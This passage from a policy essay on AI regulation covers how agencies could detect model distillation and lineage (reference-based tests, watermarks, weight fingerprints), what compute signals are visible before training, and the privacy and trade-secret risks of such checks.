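A distilled model doesn't inherit its teacher's weights, so weight tests can't detect the relationship. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure how much better the suspect model predicts each possible teacher's text than an earlier version of the suspect model does. The best candidate is the teacher whose text shows the largest improvement in prediction.

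This method identifies the teacher very well when the true one is on the list of candidates. It was right for all 19 models that Rawat and colleagues distilled themselves, choosing among four candidates, and for all seven public models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, choosing among ten. A regulator has a harder problem, because it doesn't know whether there was a teacher at all. The method determined this correctly in 82.9 percent of cases when it had been trained on other students of the same teachers, but in only 60.5 percent when it hadn't, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

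The test also requires the teacher's full reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, the method never identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. Several closed developers hide their models' reasoning, so the test may fail for the teachers that other companies most want to copy. A positive result is also weak evidence of how much a developer relied on the teacher, since the signal appeared after training on only 32 examples. A rule that applied to any detectable distillation could therefore cover a developer that had barely used distillation.

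Developers can make distillation easier to detect by watermarking their models' text with a hidden statistical pattern. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports detecting 96 to 100 percent of models distilled from watermarked teachers, at a setting meant to wrongly flag no more than 5 percent of other models. But the method works only if the teacher's developer added the watermark before the distillation, and Rawat and colleagues cite research in which further training weakened or removed such marks.

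### What an agency can see before release

A developer planning a run of 10^26 operations needs tens of thousands of chips, a building and a large supply of electricity, so chip sellers, landlords and power companies all know something about the project months before a model exists. Starting from an open model requires only a copy of the weights. Barnett puts the size of the leading open models at about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A website may record the download, but not the copies that people pass on. Open training code probably leaves no recognizable mark on the finished model.

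An agency can therefore investigate compute before training, but it usually can't test a model's ancestry until the model is finished. This makes open-source reliance especially hard to enforce as a trigger for a license to train. The trigger is more workable at release, when the agency can demand the weights.

How good the tests must be depends on the developer's incentives. If building on an open model leads to extra scrutiny, developers will want to hide it, and the agency will have to check every possible parent. If naming an already licensed base shortens the review, developers will volunteer the name, and the agency only has to confirm one relationship. Some might name a false parent, but weight comparisons can expose that too. In September 2024, outsiders compared weights to refute claims about Reflection-70B, which its makers had advertised as a breakthrough fine-tune.

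### Privacy and trade secrets

Each of these checks gives the agency information that a company would rather keep private. A rival who learned of a sudden rise in a developer's chip-hours could infer that a new model is coming. Detailed cloud records could also expose the work of hospitals or banks that rent the same kind of chips but have nothing to do with frontier AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that closer monitoring can infringe civil liberties, and that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a chip registry. It also mentions legal complications in moving cloud data between Europe and the United States.

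An agency can reduce the risk of exposing confidential information by collecting less of it. It might ask cloud companies only for the total chip-hours used by each customer near the threshold, and request details when that total conflicts with a developer's report. McKernon and colleagues want registry entries kept confidential, and the AI Act already obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets it obtains during enforcement. But a central store of details about every frontier model would still be an attractive target for theft, which confidentiality rules don't prevent.

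Weight tests pose the greatest risk, because anyone who steals a copy of the weights has the model. The agency may not need a copy, since a developer could instead send a modelDNA fingerprint, which takes up about 1.5 megabytes and contains only a small sample of the weights. The agency would then have to trust that the developer had fingerprinted the right model, unless an inspector ran the tool on the developer's computers. Lineage tests also raise a privacy concern for volunteers who publish models under pseudonyms. *Training Leaves Traces* notes that these tests can reveal connections between models that their developers reasonably expected to keep anonymous.
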